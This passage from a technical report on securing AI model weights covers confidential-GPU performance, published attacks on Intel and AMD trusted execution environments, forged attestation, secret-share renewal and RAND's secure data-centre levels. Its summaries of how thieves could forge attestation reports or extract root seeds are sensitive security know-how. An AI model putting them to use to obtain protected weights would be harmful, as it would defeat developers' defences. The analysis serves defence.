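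The slower path also reduces the benefit of additional storage servers. If the virtual machine copies the weights into the GPU as they arrive, two servers sending 5 GB/s each deliver the model in 40 seconds. A third server reduces this to 36 seconds, but the secure context is then the bottleneck, so a fourth and fifth don't shorten the load time further. With several processes, the path can keep up with all five servers, and the model loads in 16 seconds, as it would without confidential mode.

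In practice the model would need more than one path anyway, since a B300 has room for only about 287 GB. Each GPU has its own encrypted connection to the CPU, and the GPUs can be in the same machine or in different ones. If m paths each carry an equal part of the model at c gigabytes per second, then

copying time = 400 / (m · c).

| Paths | Ordinary mode | One secure context per path | Several processes per path |
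|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 s | 36 s | 12 s |
| 2 | 3.6 s | 18 s | 5.9 s |
| 4 | 1.8 s | 8.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 8 | 0.9 s | 4.4 s | 1.5 s |

This assumes that the paths don't compete for the CPU, which has to encrypt everything it sends. With three or more paths, even one secure context per path is fast enough to keep up with the five storage servers, so the network becomes the bottleneck again.

Spreading the paths over several machines multiplies the available CPU power, and no machine needs to hold the whole model. A thief who broke into one of four machines would get a quarter of the weights. If different operators ran the machines, the TEEs would also keep each operator from reading its own part, which the plain division described earlier does not do.

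The drawback is slower communication between machines. In confidential mode, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, so each message travels through both CPUs and crosses the encrypted path twice. Yin and Wang estimate that each crossing adds a fixed delay of about 0.33 milliseconds. With five machines in a pipeline, that would add 3.3 milliseconds to every token. The estimate may be too high, since their 32-byte copies from the GPU took only 0.04 milliseconds. Neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured a model divided between confidential machines.

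### Effect on response times

Once the weights are in GPU memory, little data needs to cross the encrypted path, but the GPU still exchanges small messages with the CPU for every token. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 13 to 28% in four tests that kept a B300 busy. When requests arrived at a limited rate, throughput fell by only 1%, because the GPU had idle time.

The largest slowdown came from moving saved conversation data from the CPU back into the GPU, which raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

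#### Changing the schedule

After each step, the GPU copies the tokens it has chosen to the CPU, which prepares the next step. By default, vLLM overlaps these tasks so that the GPU rarely has to wait. In confidential mode, the copying can't overlap with other tasks, but vLLM still does the extra work of trying to overlap them. Yin and Wang turned off the overlap option while serving a 27-billion-parameter model to 128 users at once.

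| Mode and schedule | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, overlapping | 4,522 | 23.6 ms |
| Confidential, overlapping | 3,550 | 31.1 ms |
| Ordinary, not overlapping | 4,153 | 26.6 ms |
| Confidential, not overlapping | 4,104 | 26.9 ms |

Turning off the default schedule's overlap reduced confidential mode's loss from 21% to 9%. For a 500-token answer, this cut the added wait from 3.7 seconds to 1.6 seconds. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from giving up the overlap, since ordinary mode is hardly faster than confidential mode when neither uses it.

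The same change cut the time to restore conversation data from 935 milliseconds to 413. It helped less with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. That model's loss fell from 25% to 19%, measured against ordinary mode with overlap.

Yin and Wang also wrote a patch that lets a separate thread wait for each copy while the main program continues. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. By these figures, the patch reaches 92% of ordinary throughput and recovers about half of the gap, although Yin and Wang say it recovers up to 92% of the gap.

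Most of the B300 results come from single runs because the team had the machine for a limited time, so small differences between them may be noise. The researchers work for Phala, a company that offers confidential computing, and the server maker Supermicro lent them the hardware.

#### Lower figures from patched software

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, another company in the field. Their best results are much better than Yin and Wang's, but their results with standard software are worse. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 34 to 39% on one B200 running an 8-billion-parameter model with the serving program SGLang. They then used a version of SGLang with patches for confidential mode, including one that handles copies on a separate thread. With this version, the throughput of a 72-billion-parameter model fell by less than 1% in the main test and by 6.5% in the worst case.

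The difference between these two models overstates the effect of the patches, because fixed delays matter less when a larger model takes longer over each step. But the researchers also report that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching ordinary mode. Better software can probably remove most of the loss on one GPU.

The two teams disagree about part of the cause. Asad and Grunseid found that every command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel, which would add 2.2 milliseconds to a step with 185 commands. They could remove most of this delay with CUDA graphs, which let the CPU start a recorded sequence of operations with one command. Yin and Wang found no extra delay from starting GPU operations and instead traced the loss to small copies. Their software and workloads differed, so both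 effects could be real. Both teams agree that a serving program should avoid making the GPU wait for copies.

Asad and Grunseid tested a larger model, the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7, with patched software. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests. These figures are more reliable than most because the researchers repeated each measurement five times, and did so in two separate sessions for eight GPUs. With 256-token answers on eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14%.

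NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, tested Qwen3.5-397B at 8 bits per parameter, almost the same size as the running example, on a B300 server with patched software. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. The average loss was 3.9%, and 12 of the 14 results showed a loss of more than 2%, although NVIDIA's introduction to the results describes performance as "up to 98%" of normal.

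| Test | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang, 27 billion parameters, one B300 | Standard | 21% |
| Same test | Overlap turned off | 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8 billion parameters, one B200 | Standard | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 229 billion parameters, four B200s | Patched | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 229 billion parameters, eight B200s | Patched | 3% |
| NVIDIA, 397 billion parameters, B300 server | Patched | 1.0–7.5% |

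All three research teams have a commercial interest in showing that confidential mode is fast or that its delays are fixable. Still, they agree that the GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed, and none of them reports delays close to those of MPC. A speed loss of a few per cent seems realistic for a developer with patched software and fairly long answers. A developer with standard software should expect to lose a fifth or more on a busy GPU.

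### Several GPUs in one protected machine

A model split across GPUs sends data between them for every token, so confidential mode has to protect those links too. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches. To save time, this mode doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, so someone who tapped those links could read the data.

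Blackwell encrypts NVLink and lets several customers, usually called tenants, share one server, each with one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between the GPUs of a two-GPU tenant, about 45 times as fast as one secure context between the CPU and a GPU. When they started two such tenants side by side, each could see only its own GPUs. Assigning the GPUs to a tenant took 10 to 20 seconds, which could add as much to a cold start as the 16-second transfer in the running example.

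Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 11 to 18% and increased the time for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. This explains why encryption slowed eight GPUs more than four in their tests. Under tensor division, the GPUs must combine their results in every layer, and more GPUs create more encrypted traffic. Four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens per second as eight, so a developer could use four with little loss of speed.

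The same delay explains the poor result for short answers. While the GPUs process a prompt, they exchange data for many tokens at once, so the slower links delay them. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

#### Routing that tenants cannot check

On a shared Blackwell server, a program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches that carry data between GPUs. It runs on the host, outside the tenant's confidential virtual machine. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can check its own CPU and GPUs and see whether the links are working, but can't verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it, or where the switches send data.

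Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, so this gap alone probably doesn't let the host's operator obtain the weights. But the tenant depends on encryption alone and has no proof that its traffic stays among its own GPUs. On Hopper, by contrast, tenants can check the switches, but the links between GPUs are unencrypted.

A developer could avoid the problem by fitting the model on one GPU. At 4 bits per parameter, the running example would take up 200 GB and fit on a single B300, though the lower precision might reduce its quality.

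Future hardware may extend the protection and shorten the delays. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a Vera Rubin system that places 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain. Trusted I/O would let a GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026, but the software in the Blackwell tests still used the buffer.

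### Who can still obtain the weights

A TEE removes the host's administrators and the hypervisor from the access structure if it works as designed. Its security still depends on the companies that make the chips. Someone with AMD's root signing keys could forge a report that an ordinary virtual machine was confidential, obtain the data key from the key holders, and read the weights in main memory. Someone with NVIDIA's root signing keys could make a fake GPU look genuine and get a real confidential virtual machine to send it the weights.

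In a system with an AMD CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, either company could access the weights without the other's help, because the weights are readable inside each chip. Using both therefore adds a second point of failure. Anyone who could insert a hidden weakness in either company's firmware could also gain access alone, and outsiders can't inspect most of that firmware.

The approved software also has complete access to the weights. The hardware protects this software from the host, but not from flaws in the software itself. Anyone who can approve software without another party's agreement can therefore also obtain the weights on their own.

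Asad and colleagues note that a cloud provider usually runs both the hypervisor and the building that houses the server. The design is meant to withstand attacks by the provider through the hypervisor, but it relies on the provider not to attack the hardware. The provider can also switch the machine off at any time, since a TEE does not guarantee availability.

The benefit in the running example depends on how often the TEE still protects the weights after an attacker has breached the host's ordinary software. If it does so nine times out of ten, a host with a 5% chance of a breach has a 0.5% chance of exposing the weights, and the total risk with 3-of-5 key holders falls from 5.1% to 0.6%. With ten hosts, the chance that at least one exposes the weights falls from 40% to 4.9%, if their failures are independent. Independence is less plausible here than for storage servers, because ten hosts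 with the same chips, firmware and approved software would share any flaw in them.

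## What follows when a trusted execution environment is broken

Researchers have found flaws in Intel's and AMD's TEEs that affect whole generations of servers. An attacker has to open the server to exploit some of them, but others require only control of the host's software, which a TEE is meant to withstand.

### Attacks through the memory modules

Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt main memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. For example, someone who knows that a zero at a certain address appears as 41 can tell that the value is zero whenever 41 appears there again, even without the encryption key. Such repetitions can reveal a secret while a program is using it.

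In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this weakness with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

Researchers extracted the key that attestation reports depend on from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. Both TDX and Intel's older SGX, which protects single programs, rely on this key. Anyone who has it can sign a valid report for a computer that isn't running a TEE. The researchers also reused a genuine GPU report from another machine, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without protection.

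Researchers extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer reads the memory directly.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer costing less than 50 euros to redirect memory addresses so that an attacker can read or change protected data. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affects SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 memory that TEE.fail targets. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

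AMD and Intel both say that physical attacks of this kind are outside what their TEEs protect against. AMD plans no mitigation for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel kept to its position in its notice on the second attack (*TEE.fail*, 2025). However, Intel says a memory-integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against Battering RAM. That mode probably doesn't stop TEE.fail, which observes the memory without altering it.

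### Attacks that need only software

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. They needed administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but no physical access. They obtained the chip's root seed, a secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Other researchers had extracted such seeds, but only by physically interfering with the chip's power supply.

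The seed matters because AMD gives each firmware version a different key. In simplified form,

secret for version v = root seed hashed 255 − v times.

Firmware version 10 receives the root seed hashed 245 times. Someone who breaks into version 10 can hash its secret once more to get version 9's, but can't reverse a hash to get version 11's. Anyone with the root seed can calculate the secret for every version. They can then make a Milan server running old, insecure firmware produce a report that claims the newest version, so key holders gain nothing by insisting on up-to-date firmware.

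AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that the stage that extracts the seed required no action because it depends on the first stage. This reply is unconvincing for confidential computing, because whoever controls the host can reinstall the old firmware, and updating the firmware afterwards doesn't make a stolen seed useless. Refusing Milan chips altogether is a safer policy.

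*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attack misdirects data inside the processor while the protection is starting up, and lets the attacker read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. A malicious cloud host could use it, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

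| Attack | Access needed | Hardware | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Protected memory, including Intel SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel Xeon (4th and 5th generation, Xeon 6) and AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines |
| Seed extraction | Software and firmware control | AMD Milan | The root seed behind every attestation key |
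| Fabricked | Software control | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Protected memory and forged reports |

An intruder can repeat a software attack remotely on every vulnerable host, so locked doors and cameras offer no protection against it. A physical attack requires a visit to each server.

### One machine is enough

Suppose the five key holders in the running example release their shares to any machine with a valid report. A thief uses a stolen attestation key to sign a report for an ordinary computer and includes the thief's own transport key in the report. All five key holders find the report valid and send their shares. The thief rebuilds the data key and decrypts one of the many encrypted copies of the weights. The 3-of-5 threshold doesn't help, because the thief doesn't need to breach any key holder.

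A thief can get an attestation key without access to the developer's machines, by buying a server and attacking it at home. An AMD server would also work, even if its attestation key stayed secret, because the thief could run the approved software on it, receive the data key through normal attestation and extract that data key from memory. If the key holders accept any genuine machine in the world, a thief with the right equipment and an encrypted copy of the weights is almost certain to succeed.

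If the custodians accept only m particular machines, a thief has to break one of them. If each machine independently has probability q of being broken, the probability of compromise is 1 − (1 − q)^m, the same as with m full copies of the weights.

The TEE in the previous section still protects a breached host nine times out of ten, so q is 0.5%. If an intruder knows a software attack on the hardware, breaching the host is enough, and q rises to 5%.

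| Machines accepted (m) | TEE protects nine times in ten | TEE with a known software attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 40% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 99.4% |

Ten machines with reasonably good TEEs carry about the same risk as one machine with none. Encrypting the model with a different key for each machine would not lower this risk, since every machine ends up with the same readable weights.

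Chuang and colleagues showed that they could obtain the master key of Secret, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million, by attacking a single machine's TEE. All of Secret's machines share this key so that each can read the confidential data.

#### Limiting which machines can receive the key

A developer can lower the risk by accepting fewer machines or better-protected ones. Suppose it has 20 machines. Four use Milan chips, and each has a 5% chance of being broken. Six newer ones are on customers' premises, where staff could open them, and each has a 2% chance. The other ten are in guarded data centres, and each has a 0.5% chance.

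| Machines the key holders accept | Number | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| All the developer's machines | 20 | 31% |
| All except the Milan machines | 16 | 16% |
| Newer machines in guarded data centres | 10 | 4.9% |
| Two named machines in guarded data centres | 2 | 1.0% |

These percentages are guesses, but they show how a few weak machines can account for most of the risk. Removing the four Milan machines halves the risk and reduces serving capacity by only a fifth. The limits don't slow loading, because the storage servers never receive the key.

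The key holders also need a way to enforce limits on which machines they accept. An attestation report identifies the chip, so they can reject older generations. That blocks the use of stolen Milan seeds but doesn't stop a thief who buys a current server. Location is harder to check because an ordinary report contains no evidence of it. The strictest rule is to accept only chips on a named list. The chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip's identity, so a key from a thief's own server fails the check even though its signature is genuine.

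### Proving who controls a machine

Chip makers' answer to physical attacks is to keep servers in guarded buildings. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat a TEE is supposed to counter. Whether guarded buildings are enough depends on whom the TEE has to keep out. If the developer fears only remote intruders, a well-run data centre can make physical attacks much less likely. If it also wants to keep out the data centre's operator, it cannot rely on that operator's guards.

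The Weight Custody Manifest addresses an even harder case, in which the customer who might copy the weights controls the building and can open the servers at any time.

#### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that users should be able to verify the data centre they are trusting. They use the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that a machine is in a facility run by an identifiable provider.

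*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), built for Intel servers in Google's cloud. DCEA uses the server's trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that signs a record of the software the machine started. The provider certifies the TPM. A key holder checks that the TPM's record and the TEE's report describe the same start-up, which ties both to one physical machine. A thief with only a stolen Intel key can't supply the matching TPM record.

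DCEA requires the key holders to trust the cloud provider's certificates and its physical security. Rezabek and colleagues think this is reasonable because a provider that attacked its own customers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That argument seems fair for a large company acting deliberately, but weaker for a bribed technician or a provider under a secret government order. If the TPM evidence fails, the key holders still have the ordinary TEE guarantee.

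A simpler check is to look up the server's identifier in a public registry. According to Flashbots, a research and development organisation where several of DCEA's designers work, Google publishes a registry that shows whether an Intel server belongs to Google. The key holders then rely on Google to keep the registry accurate.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads this responsibility over several organisations, which jointly maintain a database of verified machines. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence, such as members confirming its location in person. A thief would have to deceive or corrupt a majority to get a false entry accepted, but a site's own staff could still tamper with a correctly listed machine later.

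#### TEE Anchor

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation that owns a server sign a certificate containing the unique identifier of the server's chip. During attestation, the key holder compares that identifier with the one in the chip maker's evidence. A thief can copy the public certificate but can't make the identifiers match on a different machine. The organisation can also revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker to act.

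TEE Anchor works with chips from several makers. Intel has its own version, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines for SGX and TDX only.

In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time. Sakurai contrasts this with DCEA's published figures of about 300 milliseconds to obtain evidence from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. The difference hardly matters for loading a large model. In the running example, the key can take six seconds without causing a delay, and either check fits easily within that time.

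The choice should therefore depend on whom the developer has to trust. DCEA depends on the provider and on TPMs, which Sakurai notes have had their own weaknesses. TEE Anchor depends on the organisation that signs the certificates. Anyone who steals that organisation's signing key can add a machine to the approved list, and anyone who can open a listed server can still attack it physically.

If all five key holders accept certificates from the same organisation, that organisation could obtain the weights on its own by certifying a machine it had already broken. The developer could instead have each key holder keep a separate list of approved chips. A thief would then have to get a machine onto three lists, which restores the 3-of-5 rule for new machines. Separate lists don't help if a listed machine is broken later.

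Even an honestly maintained list can include a compromised server, because someone might extract a machine's secrets before selling it to the organisation that later certifies it. Sakurai suggests resetting whatever identifying information the hardware allows before putting a machine into service, and leaves owner-resettable identifiers for future work. The developer also has to trust the supply chain, so second-hand Milan servers would be an especially poor choice.

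None of these checks stops software attacks on an approved machine. An intruder that steals the root seed of a listed Milan chip can keep forging reports for that chip even after the owner repairs the host, so the key holders have to remove the chip from their lists permanently.

### Changing memory encryption

Better hardware could remove the weakness behind TEE.fail, which is deterministic memory encryption. Early versions of SGX encrypted data differently each time the processor wrote it to memory, so an observer could not recognise repeated values, but they protected at most 512 MB. Intel adopted deterministic encryption to cover up to 1 TB on servers, and says a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing chips.

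The varying encryption also slowed the processor, which is one reason Intel discontinued it. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. To serve models now, a developer must restrict access to its machines instead. If it waits, it will still have to trust the hardware makers' new designs.

The flaw in Milan is separate and needs a different remedy. Shen and Qin recommend that future chips block changes to the fuses that store the root seed. They also suggest deriving keys from the firmware's contents instead of its version number, so that altered firmware would produce the wrong key. The second change would prevent AMD from supporting several firmware releases under the same security version, and it would disable a feature that lets newer firmware act as an older version.

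### Combining hardware from different makers

A developer could also arrange the system so that breaking one maker's TEE isn't enough. The benefit depends on what it divides between them.

Splitting the attestation evidence between two components helps only against forged reports. *CCxTrust* (2024) combines a TEE and a TPM on one platform. The TPM protects the keys that the TEE uses, and the two produce a joint attestation report, so a thief who has stolen only the TEE's attestation key should be unable to forge the whole report. However, a genuine report doesn't prevent someone who is physically attacking the machine from reading the weights on it.

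The key holders could also keep their shares of the key in TEEs from different makers. They handle only a few bytes, so this would barely affect loading time. It might reduce the 0.12% chance that a thief breaches three of the holders, but the machine that receives the key remains the greater risk.

The developer has to divide the running model to protect the weights while they are in use. Suppose it splits the model across two servers, each with a 5% chance of a software breach, and a thief has a 10% chance of knowing an attack that works on a given maker's TEE.

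| Arrangement | Chance of obtaining the whole model |
|---|---|
| One server | 0.5% |
| Model divided between two servers with the same maker's TEE | 0.025% |
| Model divided between two servers with different makers' TEEs | 0.0025% |

Using TEEs from two makers cuts the risk by a further factor of ten if the makers' flaws are independent, but they may not be. TEE.fail affects both Intel and AMD because both chose deterministic memory encryption. A thief with an attack that works on both gains as much as if the servers used the same TEE. NVIDIA's GPUs could be another shared weakness if both servers use them.

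One way to divide the model is to give each server half the layers. The studies described earlier measured the speed of TEEs and of divided models separately, so the speed of a large language model that combines them can only be estimated. Using Yin and Wang's figure for crossing the encrypted path, two confidential servers in the same rack would add about 1.3 milliseconds per token, or 0.7 seconds to a 500-token answer. If a message between them took 20 milliseconds, the same answer would take about 21 seconds longer. However, each TEE still contains a readable half of the model, and the chance that a thief gets at least one half is about 1%, twice the chance of losing the whole model from a single server.

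With MPC, each TEE would contain only secret shares, so breaking one would reveal nothing about the weights. Under this report's assumptions, two servers without TEEs have a 0.25% chance of compromise. Putting each in a different maker's TEE would lower it to 0.0025%, if flaws in the two TEEs are independent. The TEEs would probably add little delay, but the cryptography alone would still take minutes per token, based on projections by Das and colleagues.

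## Several custodians compared with one well-guarded site

The 0.12% risk for the 3-of-5 threshold applies only if the custodians' defences fail independently. One event could expose several custodians at once if they use the same software, equipment supplier, cloud provider or administrators, or answer to the same government.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five. The total risk is then

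0.01 + 0.99 · 0.0012 = 0.011, or 1.1%,

and the common event accounts for about nine tenths of it. Raising the threshold to four hardly helps. It cuts the risk from independent breaches from 0.12% to 0.003%, but the total falls only to 1.0%. More custodians don't help either if the same event would expose them too.

### Weaknesses that custodians share

The 1% is a guess, but a single flaw can affect unconnected organisations. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights cites WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. It also cites 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet connections. RAND expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time.

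The event can raise the total risk even if it exposes only some of the five custodians. The table shows the total risk when the event has a 1% chance of happening and each custodian it doesn't expose still has an independent 5% chance of a breach.

| Custodians that the event exposes | 3-of-5 threshold | 4-of-5 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| Two | 0.26% | 0.01% |
| Three | 1.1% | 0.10% |
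| Four or five | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The risk jumps once a single event exposes enough custodians to meet the threshold. With a 3-of-5 threshold, a developer should therefore ensure that no cloud provider, supplier, contractor or government has power over more than two custodians. Remote administration is easy to overlook. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, lists management networks among the routes thieves could use to take weights out of a data centre. If one contractor manages three custodians' servers, a breach of that contractor could expose all three.

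Using different suppliers helps only if a thief has to defeat more than one of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities. Both devices encrypt the data, one after the other, so a flaw in one does not expose it.

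Running full copies with several cloud providers has the opposite effect. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first leading developer to partner with all three of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. It argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. Under the running example's assumptions, readable copies at three providers would carry a 14% risk.

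### Breaching custodians one at a time

A thief can breach custodians one at a time, as with a model divided among operators. Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of being breached each year, and the thief keeps every stolen share. The chance of collecting three shares over three years is then 2.3%, about 20 times the chance in a single year.

Proactive secret sharing counters this by periodically replacing all the shares without changing the secret. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* credits the version based on Shamir's method to Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung. This version adds a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0.

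In the earlier example, five custodians hold the shares 2, 1, 4, 11 and 9 of the weight 7, modulo 13. Suppose the random polynomial is 4x + 5x². Its values for the five custodians are 9, 2, 5, 5 and 2, so their new shares are 11, 3, 9, 3 and 11. The first three custodians can still recover the weight:

3·11 − 3·3 + 9 = 33, which is 7 modulo 13.

Suppose a thief stole the first two shares before the change and the third one after it. The same formula gives 3·2 − 3·1 + 9 = 12, which is wrong. The thief can't correct the error without knowing the random polynomial.

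A party that chose that polynomial alone could link old shares to new ones. *Pivot* (2026) describes a system that keeps a master key on several servers. To prevent such linking, every server contributes its own polynomial. A renewal takes four steps.

1. Each custodian chooses a random polynomial with no constant term, which guarantees that its value at zero is 0.
2. It sends each of the others the value for that custodian's position.
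3. Each custodian adds the values it received, and its own, to its old share.
4. Once everyone has a working new share, they erase the old shares and the values they exchanged.

The total is unpredictable if at least one custodian contributes honestly. The custodians must also erase the exchanged values, because anyone who has them can turn a new share back into an old one. For example, subtracting 9 from custodian 1's new share, 11, gives its old share, 2. The custodians also need to encrypt their messages, since an eavesdropper who recorded them could use them to update a stolen share.

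#### Cost for the weights and for a key

The amount of data custodians must send depends on the size of the secret. With Shamir shares of the 400 GB model, each custodian has to send 400 GB to each of the other four, whereas a 256-bit key needs only 32 bytes per message.

| | 400 GB of weights | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by each custodian | 1,600 GB | 128 bytes |
| Sent by all five | 8,000 GB | 640 bytes |
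| Sending time at 5 GB/s | 320 s | The delay of one message |

For the weights, each custodian must also generate 800 GB of random numbers. The 320-second figure applies if each custodian can send and receive at full speed at the same time, and it excludes disk access and any checks for false contributions. If no more than two custodians are dishonest, contributions from any three are enough, which reduces the total traffic to 4,800 GB.

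Renewing the shares once a year would cut the three-year risk from 2.3% to 0.35%, and renewing them monthly would cut it to 0.003%. Monthly renewal of the full weights would take 96 TB of traffic a year, which is manageable for organisations with fast links. Hourly renewal would be practical only for an encryption key. A developer that encrypts the weights can renew just the key shares, without changing the encrypted copies.

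These risk estimates hold only if every intrusion ends before the next renewal. An intruder who is still in a custodian's systems at renewal gets the new share too, so custodians should also look for intruders and reinstall their own software. Renewal also doesn't protect against an event that exposes three custodians at once, or against a thief who already has the whole key.

Share renewal has two other uses. *PROPYLA* (2017), a paper on long-term storage, notes that some schemes can change the threshold while renewing the shares. With such a scheme, a developer could move from 3-of-5 to 4-of-6 when a custodian joins, without reassembling the weights. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies renewal to a digital signature key. A developer could protect the key that signs its approved software this way, so that a thief would need several shares from the same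 period to approve a malicious program.

### The case for one site

RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping the weights in a few closely controlled places. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and encryption where practical |
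| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, with several people approving each new one |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

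The limit on outgoing data conflicts with fast loading from several custodians. For SL4, RAND suggests capping the data that leaves a protected site each year at, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. In the running example, that is 20 GB a year, or about 630 bytes per second. At that rate, a thief inside the site would need 20 years to send out a full copy, while a custodian that can send 5 GB/s could lose the same file in 80 seconds.

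Encrypting the weights before they leave the site reduces this problem, but their safety then depends on the key. Servers inside the site can still load the model from one another at full speed, because the limit applies only at the boundary. A developer can therefore get much of the speed of parallel loading without involving another organisation.

The limit may be impractical for a busy public service. At 630 bytes per second, the whole site could send out about 160 tokens of plain text per second. A single B300 GPU produced more than 4,000 per second in the tests described earlier, although with a smaller model. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. RAND also warns that a thief might copy the weights at only 4 bits each, which would halve the 20 years needed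 to steal them, or might need only part of a model.

Thiergart and colleagues go further in concentrating the weights. Their draft requires each "weight enclave", the isolated area where software can use the weights directly, to be in a single facility. Anyone moving more data out than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted physical media. They leave open whether long-distance links can withstand a capable state, even with several encryption devices in series. If those links can't be secured, dividing a running model between distant custodians would be unsuitable against such an attacker.

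#### RAND's design for a secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design combines three main protections.

Partitioning divides the system into parts with different permissions, so that a breach of the software that receives prompts, for example, need not expose the weights. Data diodes are links that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a design obeys its rules for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. RAND applies formal verification to the protocols that pass data between the partitions.

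Each protection has limits. A link that carries answers out could also carry weights if an attacker controlled what entered it, so security depends as much on the partition behind the link as on the link's direction. A proof covers only the rules and equipment that the designers described, and it can't rule out that a guard has been bribed.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access will make the sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices in a separate exercise on protecting an AI data centre from a state. They chose custom equipment, no networking, minimal staff on site and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. Such a service could analyse batches of documents but would be poorly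 suited to running a chatbot.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable, but it now says these sites can be built with proven technologies. Their narrower purpose probably explains much of the change, since the earlier report was concerned with models that must be available online. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so perhaps no one has yet tested a complete site against a serious attack.

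#### Comparing the risks

Suppose one highly secure site stores and runs the model, and has a 1% chance of a breach. If five custodians instead store the weights under a 3-of-5 threshold, and an ordinary host runs the model, the total risk is 6.1%, including the 1% chance of the common event. Most of this risk again comes from the host.

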